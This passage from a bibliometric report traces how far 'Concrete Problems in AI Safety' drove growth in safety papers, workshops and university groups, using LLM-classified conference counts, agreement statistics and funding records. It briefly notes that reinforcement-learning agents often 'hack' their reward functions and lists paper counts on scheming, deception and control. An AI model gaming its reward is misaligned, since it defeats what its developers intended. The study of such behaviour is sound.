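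Their keywords only partly match the 2016 agenda. They searched for "safe exploration" and "scalable supervision", the 2016 paper's other name for scalable oversight. They left out "distributional shift" because researchers use the term in so many areas of machine learning. Most of the robustness papers they found were about adversarial examples, which make up almost all of the largest of the eight clusters.

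"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is not in any of the eight clusters. On CSET's map, it is in a different cluster, made up of 1,268 papers on the future of AI, which Toner and Acharya describe separately. Only about 41% of these papers seemed relevant to safety, and many of the rest were philosophy or futurism. The 2016 paper is the second most cited work in the cluster. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is third, and the first is *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book predicting that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence within decades.

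This placement is odd for a paper that set out to discuss accidents without superintelligence. It suggests that by 2021, when CSET drew the clusters, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had closer citation links to general writing about AI risk than to the experimental work it had called for. One paper's position on a map is weak evidence, however, because robustness researchers may have cited it often, but not enough to outweigh its links to the general writing.

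### Whether the growth began in 2016

Most of these counts start too late to show whether anything changed in 2016. ETO's three editions begin in 2017, 2018 and 2019. Georgetown's yearly figures for all AI publications, shown in Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), begin in 2016. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's chart begins in 2015, which leaves one full year before "Concrete Problems" for comparison.

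Longer-running publication counts for particular topics were already rising before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was posted in June 2016, and Juric and colleagues date the general increase to 2015. AI ethics had grown steadily since 2003 and much faster since 2010, although AI policy hardly existed as a research topic until 2018. Papers in the CSET study's reward-learning clusters were appearing at a steady rate in the early 2010s, and the three most cited works in those clusters date from 2000, 2004 and 2009. Even the cluster that contains "Concrete Problems" had grown steadily since 2010, with no sudden change after the paper appeared.

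CSET found almost no papers in its robustness clusters before 2014, slow growth from about 2015, and rapid growth from about 2017, when research prompted by "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would have started to appear. But these clusters are dominated by work on adversarial examples, a topic with its own founding papers, published in 2014 and 2015. The discovery of such a striking failure could have led to a rush of papers two or three years later without a research agenda to prompt them. Interpretability research also grew quickly in the second half of the decade. CSET suggests that the General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law adopted in 2016, may have helped in Europe, since it seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

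Only the Scopus study shows a clear jump in publications just after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in 2016. It found 12 publications from 2012 to 2016, then 10 in 2017 alone, and the annual number kept rising for several years. If papers appeared independently of one another, the probability of such a jump by chance would be well under 1%. They aren't fully independent, because a single workshop can publish several at once, and workshop proceedings from one publisher supply 31 of the 608 records. Still, the increase lasted too long for one workshop to explain it.

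The abrupt rise was in the use of the phrase "AI safety", which is in the title of the 2016 paper. Research on the underlying topics had already been growing. Most likely, more researchers began to describe their work as AI safety from about 2017, some working on new problems and others on subjects they would have studied anyway. The 2016 paper is a plausible source for the name, but other sources were also in circulation. In a summary of the CSET study, Acharya asked whether each area's founding papers or events such as the 2017 Asilomar conference on the future of AI had driven its growth, but he left the question open.

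A researcher could distinguish new research from relabeled research by collecting every paper on a fixed topic, such as safe exploration, from 2010 to 2020, whatever name the papers used for it. The researcher would then count each year's papers and calculate the fraction that mentioned AI safety. If the fraction jumped after 2016 while the number of papers kept to its earlier trend, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would have renamed a line of work that was growing without it. If the number grew faster than both its earlier trend and machine learning as a whole, that would be better evidence that "Concrete Problems" had drawn people to the topic.

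## Safety papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, and most of their reviewers work on something other than safety. If safety papers make up a growing share of their proceedings, machine-learning researchers have probably turned towards the subject. The number of hits in a database is weaker evidence of this.

The figures of 0.3% for 2019 and 8.3% for 2026 come from a public tracker released in 2026. Its compilers collected the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers the three conferences had accepted since 2019 and had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assign each paper to one of four classes. The safety class is defined narrowly, centred on misalignment and on "frontier" systems, the most capable of their time. The other classes are truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.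 The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class.

| Year | Papers on safety | Safety's share | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

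The 2026 row doesn't include NeurIPS, which will hold its workshops between 11 and 13 December (NeurIPS, 2026). ICLR and ICML alone accepted more safety papers in 2026 than all three conferences did in 2025. If NeurIPS accepts about 5,300 papers, as it did in 2025, and the share on safety is the same as at ICLR and ICML, the total for 2026 will be around 1,440 safety papers.

The compilers revised their instructions to the model until its labels fitted their criteria. They published the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can look up a doubtful case, but they gave no error rate with these totals. The proceedings leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, so the compilers present the totals as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not of the safety field's size.

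### Growth of the count and of the share

The number of safety papers accepted at the three conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 744 in 2025, a factor of 82.7. Over the same period, the total number of accepted papers grew by a factor of 4.54, or 29% a year, and the share of them that were about safety grew by a factor of 18.2, or 62% a year. Multiplied together, and allowing for rounding, these give the growth in safety papers, which averaged 109% a year.

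If safety had kept its 2019 share of accepted papers, the three conferences would have accepted about 41 safety papers in 2025, so their overall growth explains very little of this rise. But in Georgetown's much broader database, overall growth could account for about half of the safety articles published in 2022.

The 83-fold figure is so large mainly because it starts from only nine papers in 2019. If the model had missed three safety papers that year, the correct factor would be 62. From 2020, when there were 26 safety papers, to 2025, the number rose 29-fold, as the number of all accepted papers rose 3.3-fold and safety's share of them rose 8.6-fold. The gain in percentage points depends much less on the starting year. Safety's share rose 5.7 points from 2019 to 2025 and 5.4 points from 2020 to 2025.

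Most of the rise is also recent. The years 2024 to 2026 account for 59% of all accepted papers but 91% of the safety papers. The safety share of accepted papers rose from 0.7% in 2020 to 1.5% in 2023. It then grew 2.7-fold in 2024 and has since risen by about two percentage points a year. Researchers wrote most of the papers in the 2024 proceedings between mid-2023 and spring 2024, about seven years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, and that gap affects how much of the rise can be credited to it.

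### A second count, with two stages

Silva's study with Serena Oduro covers ten conferences from 2020 to 2025: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the general AI conference AAAI, three conferences on language processing and three on ethics. They examined whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names a Black community. Silva sorted 69,290 papers to find the ones on safety, and the resulting count is useful for other purposes too.

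The sorting had two stages. First, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash put every paper into one of four classes, with instructions to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, because a later check could remove a paper kept by mistake but not recover a lost one. This stage kept 3,172 papers as safety. Then another version of the same model reread those papers' abstracts with longer instructions and scored each paper 1 if safety was a side note, 2 if it was as important as the paper's other aims, and 3 if it was the main aim. Silva dropped the papers that scored 1, which left 2,182.

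The number of confirmed safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). It grew by a factor of 3.6 from 2023 to 2024, compared with 3.7 in the tracker.

Silva checked the labels by running a model from a different family, Gemma 4, on samples of 400 papers for the first stage and 454 for the second. Raw agreement between two models can mislead here. Since nearly all the papers belong in the "drop" pile, two models that dropped papers at random would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

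κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At the screening stage, the study's model kept 12.1% of the papers and Gemma would have kept 12.5%. The two models agreed on 98% of papers, compared with about 78% if they had chosen at random at those rates. This gives a kappa of 0.89, where 0 means the models agree no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agree.

At the confirmation stage the two models agreed on 85% of papers, but kappa was only 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.61). Most papers that reach this stage pass it, so chance agreement is high, at about 72% when calculated from the published figures. Silva points out that kappa falls sharply when one label is much more common than the other, and also reports a Gwet's AC1 of 0.79. This measure estimates chance agreement differently and is less affected by the imbalance.

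One of the study's two authors, who has a background in AI engineering, then read the abstracts on which the models disagreed. This reader agreed with the study's model in 29 of 34 cases on confirmation, and with Gemma in 18 of 30 on screening. All 18 were papers that the study had kept and the reader would have dropped, and screening, as the first stage, was meant to err in that direction. Neither kappa measures accuracy, because both models could misclassify a paper in the same way, and nobody in the study rechecked the papers on which they agreed.

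### How much the growth factor depends on borderline papers

The weaker label matters more than its place in the method suggests. Silva reports that the confirmed share is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points below the screened share in every year, and takes the constant gap as a sign that the lenient screen did not create the growth. That is right about the rise in percentage points, which is nearly six for both shares. But adding the same gap to a very small share in 2020 and a larger one in 2025 greatly reduces the ratio between them. On these figures, the screened share was roughly 2% to 2.5% in 2020 and about 8% in 2025.

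| Series | Growth factor, safety papers | Growth factor, accepted papers | Growth factor, safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, 2019 to 2025 | 83 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Tracker, 2020 to 2025 | 29 | 3.3 | 8.6 |
| Silva, confirmed papers, 2020 to 2025 | 38 | 2.9 | 13 |
| Silva, all screened papers, 2020 to 2025 (estimated) | 10 to 12 | 2.9 | 3.4 to 4 |

Safety's share therefore grew fourfold or thirteenfold, depending on whether the count includes papers that the second model labelled as treating safety as a side topic. The two models' labels agreed least on this category. A single growth factor for this literature is hard to interpret without knowing which papers it leaves out.

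The tracker and Silva's study agree closely on the shares. For 2023 both give 1.5%, and for 2025 the tracker gives 6.1% and Silva's study 6.4%. This is weak confirmation, because the two counts share most of their data and methods. They list the same number of accepted papers for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and differ by one in 2024. Both use DeepSeek models to classify papers from titles and abstracts alone. Their four classes are almost identical, and all seventeen of the tracker's safety subfields are among Silva's nineteen. The agreement shows that the procedure gives similar results when repeated. If DeepSeek's models tend to label papers as safety research when a human specialist would not, both counts contain that error.

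### Broader definitions

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, uses a different model and a broader definition of safety, which includes robustness and all kinds of interpretability. Roytburg and Miller studied whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together, and found that more than 80% of collaborations are within one of the two groups. They used a keyword search to select 11,831 of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to narrow these to 6,442. Of those, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

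In their tests on a hand-labelled set, the safety keywords caught 91% of the safety papers but also matched 41% of the papers that had nothing to do with either subject. A similar error could inflate the counts from the database searches that had no second filter. The language model rejected nearly half of the papers the keywords had selected at NeurIPS but only 2% at ICLR, an odd difference given how similar the two conferences' papers are.

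Roytburg and Miller also had two people check 120 of the model's decisions, and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two readers. However, 0.925 is their raw rate of agreement, since they agreed on 111 of the 120 papers. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the real value must be lower, and the reported figure cannot be compared with Silva's 0.89.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" helped to shape this count. Roytburg and Miller chose their safety keywords by reading surveys that cover the paper's five problems, and the keywords they print include "reward hacking", "distributional shift" and "scalable oversight", but not "safe exploration" or "side effects". Using these keywords to measure the 2016 paper's influence would therefore be partly circular. The data also cannot settle the timing of the growth, because they start in 2020 and lack the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML,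 and the yearly totals appear only as a chart.

Silva matched 4,317 papers that also appear in Roytburg and Miller's study. Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 of these as safety. Silva's screen classed only 27% of those 1,882 as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. On ethics papers, the two studies agreed 81% of the time. Changing from Roytburg and Miller's broad definition to Silva's narrow one thus removes nearly three-quarters of the safety papers at these conferences, a far larger effect than any difference between language models.

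The AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts papers in a still broader category, responsible AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) divides this category into privacy and data governance, fairness, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports 992 such papers at leading AI conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a 28.8% increase that continued a steady rise since 2019.

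That same year, the tracker's safety papers rose by 266%, while all accepted papers at its three conferences rose by 35%. If the conferences in Stanford's count grew at a similar pace, responsible AI only held its share or lost a little. Silva's ethics class likewise stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout, and safety overtook it only in 2025. The 2024 jump was therefore in research on the alignment, security and inner workings of language models, while research on the harms of AI in general grew about as fast as the conferences.

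Later figures from the AI Index may not be comparable with this series. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds environmental sustainability, human autonomy, and human oversight to its list of responsible AI topics. If its count of papers uses the longer list, some of any increase will come from the new topics.

### What the papers study

Six subfields account for almost 90% of the safety papers in both the tracker and Silva's study. *Alignment training* means training a model to behave as its developers intend, often with human feedback. *Red-teaming* means attacking a model to learn how it fails, and *safeguards* are filters and other defences against misuse.

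| Subfield | Tracker, three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | Silva, ten conferences, 2020 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| All others | 267 (11%) | 237 (11%) |

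The boundary between adversarial robustness and red-teaming differs between the two counts, probably because both subfields involve attacking a model. Together, the subfields make up 25% of the papers in each count.

Scalable oversight is the only one of the 2016 paper's five problems with its own subfield. Work on reward hacking in language models probably falls under alignment training. Several subjects that are prominent in public debate have few papers. The tracker lists 34 on scheming and deception by AI systems, 9 on control (keeping a system from doing harm even if it tries to) and 3 on biological risk. Some work on these subjects was published outside the proceedings, in the reports and blog posts that the tracker's compilers mention.

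Interpretability ranks first partly because Silva's instructions count research as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even when it studies a toy model. Researchers often write such papers partly out of scientific curiosity. The abstracts of 37% of all confirmed safety papers describe no harm of any kind. Counting only work that aims to prevent accidents would give a smaller total.

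The mix of topics has changed since 2020, but the two counts differ on which topic was largest that year. In Silva's data, interpretability and monitoring made up 56% of safety papers in 2020 and 33% in 2025, while papers on attacking, constraining or testing models rose from 18% to 60%. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it only in 2023. The seven extra conferences in Silva's study may explain part of the difference. The 2020 counts are also small, at 34 papers in one and 26 in the other, so classifying a few borderline papers differently could reverse the order, and neither count reliably shows what safety researchers were working on that year.

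A subject's share can also fall when its number of papers does not. Silva's safety papers included 6 on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and act, in 2020 and about 8 in 2025. The subject's share fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the number of papers on other safety subjects grew much faster.

Nearly all of this research consists of measurements on models. By Silva's count, 94% of the safety papers rely on automated metrics, 38% examine a model's internals and 21% design attacks, while about 1% study people. A doctoral student can do most of this work with a downloaded language model and some rented computing time, without access to a company's laboratory.

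### Who writes them

The tracker's compilers also searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names from a list of safety organisations and their funders. They then had a language model check whether each match was a real affiliation or grant. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text they could obtain had at least one such affiliation or grant.

In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were linked to an organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 of 954 were, or 16%. The number of linked papers grew 30-fold, and the number without a link rose from 4 to 804. Nine papers are too few for a precise percentage, but even the bottom of the 95% interval for 2019, which runs from about 27% to 81%, is well above 16%. If the compilers applied the same test throughout, about a third of the papers from 2019 to 2025 had a link, twice the proportion for 2026.

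The compilers estimate that their search missed about 10% of affiliations, such as a mentor thanked deep in an appendix. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only to 17% or 18%. The search's fixed list of names is a bigger worry because it may omit recently founded organisations, which would matter more in 2026 than in 2019.

MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, led the most papers, with 48. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, is credited with 46, but the compilers say they were lenient towards non-commercial institutions and included some papers that Mila's members only co-wrote or mentored. Google DeepMind led 42 papers and had at least one author on 107. OpenAI had at least one author on 74, and Anthropic on 51.

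Open Philanthropy is thanked in 120 papers, far more than any other charitable funder. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants for similar purposes, is thanked in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Open Philanthropy recommended "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 as a guide to the research it wanted to fund, so the paper could have influenced later work through its grants. Those grants could explain at most the 120 papers, which are about 5% of the total.

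Researchers with no link to a safety organisation may still have read the 2016 paper or taken its research problems from someone who had. Acknowledgements list a project's funders but seldom the source of its idea.

### The missing early years

The tracker starts in 2019 and the other two studies of individual papers start in 2020, so none of these counts covers the period just after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was published.

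The gap is less serious for the narrow definition than it may seem, because the tracker found only nine safety papers in 2019. The yearly number therefore rose by at most nine between 2016 and 2019. Unless the classifier is badly wrong about 2019, the framing in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" either had very little effect on the proceedings in that time or affected papers that are now classified differently.

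The second possibility is real, because the narrow definition excludes experiments on small systems. Under Silva's rules, work on uncertainty estimates and on the robustness of narrow image models counts as reliability research. So would the 2016 paper's suggestion of building a speech recogniser that detects when its output is uncertain. The experiment with an agent pushing a block among vases would probably count as general machine learning. Silva found research on cautious reinforcement learning in that class, among papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety.

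The same rules build some growth into the later figures. If a research group published an attack on an image classifier in 2019 and an attack on a chatbot in 2024, Silva's rules would put the first paper under reliability and the second under safety, even though the group studied the same question in both. As language models became the main object of study in machine learning, whole lines of research could have moved into the safety class. Dividing the number of safety papers by the number of papers about language models, instead of by all accepted papers, would show how much of the rise is due to this move, but none of these studies does so.

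Combining the reliability and safety classes would avoid part of the problem, and Silva plans to release the labels for both. The years before 2019 would still need to be labelled, which anyone could do by running the tracker's public instructions and code on the proceedings from 2013 to 2018. The most relevant numbers would be those for reliability, since that class probably includes most early research on distributional shift.

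## Safety workshops at the three conferences

Workshops give some idea of safety research before 2019, a period that the counts of accepted safety papers leave out. In 2016, ICML and NIPS (renamed NeurIPS in 2018) each hosted a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". The ICML workshop was on 23 June, two days after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, so the paper cannot have caused it, though some of the same people worked on both.

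### The ICML workshop of June 2016

ICML asked for workshop proposals by 12 February 2016 and promised decisions by 18 March. Applicants had to describe the topic, the motivation and the speakers, and state whether they had secured funding. The organisers had therefore worked out their plan at least 130 days before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out.

*CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), a call for papers posted on 5 April, asked how anyone can be confident that a system that worked well in the past will cope with new or hostile inputs. It proposed three themes: robustness to such inputs, adaptation to large changes between training and use, and monitoring, which meant giving people the tools to judge whether a large system still works and to step in when it doesn't. The first two overlap heavily with distributional shift in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and monitoring comes close to scalable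 oversight. *CfP* didn't mention side effects or reward hacking.

Steinhardt had five co-organisers: Percy Liang of Stanford, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. Steinhardt was the only one of the six who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

The accounts of who paid for the workshop differ slightly. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists it among the workshops the institute co-organised and sponsored, although none of the six organisers gave the institute as an affiliation. Open Philanthropy credits its own grant of $1,186,000 to the institute for a 2015 competition for research proposals. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, lists the workshop under the $255,160 that Liang won in that competition. These accounts are consistent if Open Philanthropy's money reached the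 workshop through the institute, perhaps by way of Liang's grant. None gives the cost of the workshop.

The Future of Life Institute's grant competition links the workshop to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" more closely than the list of organisers does. All six organisers except Weller wrote papers that the institute counts among the 2016 results of its grants. Among those who wrote "Concrete Problems", Christiano had a grant from the competition, Steinhardt had written one of those papers with Liang, and Amodei sat on the panel that judged the proposals. Open Philanthropy reports that Amodei argued for eleven proposals in the first round, that ten of them went through, and that four won grants. It doesn't name the four, so Liang's may or may not have been among them.

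The workshop and the paper therefore probably both came from a small circle of researchers and funders who had been trying since 2015 to get machine-learning researchers interested in safety. It is plausible that Steinhardt was already drafting the paper when he proposed the workshop, and that ideas passed from one to the other, but that would mean the ideas could reach a major conference without the published paper.

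According to Kumar, the participants discussed estimating cause and effect from medical records and other data, defending classifiers against attacks on their training and test data, and training reinforcement-learning systems to avoid risk when their model of the world may be wrong. They also discussed proving that a learned strategy obeys a formal specification, and having a "red team" tamper with a system's data to see what breaks. Liang thought that a research community was "coalescing nicely around these questions". As an organiser, he would naturally think well of the meeting, but his remark suggests that the paper already had a community to reach.

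### Calls for papers before and after the paper

Steinhardt ran a second workshop under the same title at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December 2016. He posted the call for papers on 13 September, twelve weeks after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out. Since he led both workshops, comparing their calls for papers provides a small before-and-after test of the paper's effect.

In the second call, Steinhardt kept robustness, adaptation and monitoring and added two themes. The first, awareness, meant that a system should recognise when it can no longer make reliable predictions. This was mostly a rearrangement, since he had already asked in April how a system could identify bad inputs and respond cautiously. The second, value learning, in which a system works out what people want, was new and bears on the problem of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

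A change of organisers could explain the addition of value learning just as well. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto had joined the team, and the two MIRI researchers and Dietterich had left. Hadfield-Menell had a paper at the same conference on machines that learn a person's goals by working with that person. NIPS's own description of the workshop, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, lists only the other four themes, though it does mention "distributional shift".

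Steinhardt co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" but did not cite it in the September call. Calls for papers rarely include references, so this is weak evidence that the paper made no difference. But the two calls are similar enough that the second workshop looks like a continuation of the first. Its sponsors were Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. CSER reports that the workshop featured 29 papers, which it describes as AI safety papers.

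The five problems are much easier to recognise in the programme of SafeML, a 2019 ICLR workshop. Krakovna (2019) explains in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that she and her co-organisers arranged it under three headings. Specification, or defining what a system is for, included reward hacking and side effects. Robustness included safe exploration, and it also included adaptation, which covers much of what the 2016 paper called distributional shift. Assurance covered monitoring and understanding a system. Three of the five problems therefore appear under the paper's names for them, but the organisers placed them in a different scheme, next to fairness, preference learning and verification.

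This is the best evidence in these programmes that the paper's list of problems had become common vocabulary. But Krakovna had commented on a draft of the paper, so her use of its terms is weak evidence that researchers without ties to the paper had adopted them. According to her, one of the workshop's main goals was to bring together people working on near-term and long-term safety, which had also been a purpose of the paper's framing in 2016.

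A more recent workshop, described in *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Embodied and Safe-Assured Robotic Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), focuses instead on the trustworthiness of robots and self-driving vehicles, meaning their safety, reliability and predictable behaviour. Cao, Zhu and colleagues worry that many of these machines still work as "black boxes". The cleaning robot that "Concrete Problems" used as an example in 2016 would fit the workshop's subject, but people who build robots have reason to care about these issues even if they have never read a research agenda.

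### Which workshops count

A reasonable rule for counting safety workshops is to include those whose own descriptions give the safety or reliability of learning systems as the main aim and cover more than one way these systems can fail. Workshops on a single kind of failure, one type of machine, or policy are then borderline cases.

| Conference | Workshop | Main subject | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|
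| ICML 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring | Yes |
| NIPS 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | The same, plus a system's awareness of its limits | Yes |
| ICML 2017 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | Robustness, awareness, adaptation | Yes |
| NIPS 2017 | Aligned Artificial Intelligence | Systems that achieve what their users intend | Yes |
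| ICLR 2019 | Safe Machine Learning (SafeML) | Specification, robustness, assurance | Yes |
| ICML 2019 | Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning | Unfamiliar inputs and misplaced confidence | Borderline |
| ICML 2019 | Security and Privacy of Machine Learning | Manipulation, misuse and loss of privacy | Borderline |
| ICLR 2021 | Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems | Attacks on models, and limits on unsafe behaviour | Yes |
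| NeurIPS 2022 | ML Safety Workshop | Safety of machine learning in general | Yes |
| ICML 2025 | Technical AI governance | Exchange between researchers and policy experts | Borderline |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Embodied and Safe-Assured Robotic Systems | Safety of robots and vehicles | Borderline |

The table lists only some of the workshops, so the number of rows for each year doesn't indicate a trend. The conferences also hosted workshops in 2023 and 2024 on subjects such as safe generative AI and interpretability.

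The borderline cases are hard to settle. The description of the 2019 workshop on uncertainty (ICML, 2019) gives the example of a network that learned to read handwritten digits and confidently identifies a picture of a cat as a digit. This is the 2016 paper's problem of distributional shift, and the description uses that term. ICML's *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (2019) covers deliberate manipulation or misuse of models, which the 2016 paper had set aside as a related problem. Yet *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, by Chen, Xie and colleagues, combined these attacks with safety constraints, such as a rule that a self-driving car should not hit pedestrians. Counting only one of these last two workshops would mean treating similar research differently.

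The early workshops were also largely the work of a few people. Steinhardt helped to organise at least three of the first four in the table. He and Duvenaud organised "Aligned Artificial Intelligence" in December 2017 with Hadfield-Menell, David Krueger and Anca Dragan. In the workshop's description, they compare a machine to an employee whose incentives differ from the employer's, and note that reinforcement-learning agents often "hack" their reward functions. If Steinhardt had taken up another subject in 2016, there might have been only one workshop in those two years, or none.

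The workshop title changed from "reliable" to "aligned" within months, although three of the NIPS 2016 organisers were still involved. *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, the description of ICML's August 2017 workshop, gives the goal as advancing "reliability in machine learning". None of the first four titles contains "safe" or "safety", so a search for those words would find nothing until SafeML in 2019 and would make the subject look newer than it was.

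*Deep Safety* (2017), the Future of Life Institute's report on that year's NIPS, gives one participant's general sense that "near-term AI safety is now mainstream" and that long-term safety was slowly getting there. Its evidence includes the alignment workshop, but also a keynote on fairness, workshops on security and a debate on interpretability, all subjects outside the five problems.

### Safety's share of all workshops

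ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) lists 23 workshops, of which only "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" (4%) meets the rule. Adding the workshops on interpretability, differential privacy (a way of using data without exposing the people in it) and anomaly detection would raise the share to 17%. The anomaly-detection workshop's organisers were thinking of credit-card fraud and earthquakes, though researchers use similar methods to detect unfamiliar inputs.

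The three conferences had far larger programmes in 2026, and many more people wanted to run a workshop than could.

| Conference, 2026 | Proposals | Workshops accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 454 | 102 | 22% |
| ICML | 247 | 44 | 18% |
| ICLR | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| Total | 836 | 186 | 22% |

If safety had the same share of these 186 workshops as it had at ICML in 2016, about eight would be on safety. That would be a large increase on the two held in 2016, but only a number above eight would show that safety had grown faster than other subjects. This comparison is fragile, because ICML had only one safety workshop in 2016, and a second would have doubled the benchmark to about sixteen.

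Some of the 2019 increase in any total for the three conferences would also come from a change in format at ICLR. According to Krakovna, ICLR first hosted workshops on particular topics that year. Before that, it had a single track for workshop papers, so researchers could not have held a workshop like SafeML there in 2017, however many wanted one.

### Rooms, proposals and money

Conferences can only accept as many workshops as they have rooms for. ICLR (2026) states that it accepted 40 proposals based on the number of rooms available at its venue in Rio de Janeiro. NeurIPS, which will meet in three cities this year, told applicants that Paris and Atlanta could each host 9 to 13 workshops a day and Sydney considerably more. It later announced that it had accepted 48 for Sydney, 28 for Paris and 26 for Atlanta.

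The number of workshops at ICML has less than doubled since 2016, from 23 to 44, while demand has grown much faster. Workshop proposals rose by about 65% in one year, from about 150 in 2025 to 247 in 2026 (ICML, 2026). Because workshop slots are limited, many more researchers can take up a subject without any increase in the number of workshops on it.

Conference organisers also try to vary the programme. In 2016, the ICML chairs wanted "high-quality workshops on a diverse set of topics". Under such a policy, the first good proposal on safety has a better chance than the fifth, so the number of accepted safety workshops probably rises more slowly than interest does. The share of all proposals, accepted or rejected, that are about safety would be a better measure. Attendance and submission figures would also help, since a workshop with 29 papers and one with 300 each count as one workshop.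 NeurIPS requires anyone who wants to repeat a workshop to report how many papers it received and accepted, so the conference already has some of these figures.

Workshops held also have to be counted separately from workshops attended. The Future of Life Institute reports that its grants funded 15 workshops, but its headline figure for 2016 is 87, which includes workshops where its grantees only took part. Elsewhere in the same report, it says they attended "over 60" workshops and conferences.

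Running a workshop costs little. NeurIPS (2026) provides a room, equipment and some free registrations but doesn't pay for organisers' or speakers' travel, and some organisers have raised outside money to bring speakers in. Open Philanthropy has made several small grants for workshops. It gave Stanford $6,771 for a NIPS workshop on machine learning and computer security. It also gave ICLR $3,500 for best-paper awards at a virtual workshop on trustworthy machine learning, and then $3,000 for the 2021 workshop on security and safety. Longterm Wiki's *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* records another $12,545 for the governance workshop in 2025.

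These four grants total $25,816, about a tenth of Liang's research grant from the 2015 competition. Most of the workshops would probably have gone ahead without them, since conferences provide rooms for the workshops they accept, and prizes mainly affect who submits. The 2016 workshop may be an exception, because it was the first of its series, its organisers had to declare their funding before ICML accepted it, and five of the six organisers had links to the same grants programme. Open Philanthropy later judged that the workshop had helped to build the field, though it was judging the work of one of its own advisers.

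## University groups working on safety

Starting a research group is a longer commitment to a subject than organising a workshop, because workshop organisers can drop the subject once the event is over. A professor who starts a group takes on doctoral students for about five years each, and some of those students become professors themselves.

The table lists fifteen groups in the order they began. Most of the dates and subjects come from a directory of safety organisations that one researcher compiled in 2025, using an AI search tool and the organisations' websites. The directory dates Jacob Steinhardt's and David Krueger's groups to 2016, which is probably when the two men began working on safety. Steinhardt was still a student when "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, and Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020) lists him as an adviser to two doctoral students at Berkeley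 by May 2020. Krueger was a student in Montreal in 2016 and moved to Cambridge in about 2021.

| Began | Group | University | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | UC Berkeley | Systems that learn what people want |
| 2018 | Stanford Center for AI Safety | Stanford | Verification, autonomous vehicles |
| 2018 | Scott Niekum's group | Massachusetts Amherst | Reinforcement learning |
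| By 2020 | Jacob Steinhardt's group | UC Berkeley | General technical safety |
| 2020 | Sharon Li's group | Wisconsin–Madison | Language models |
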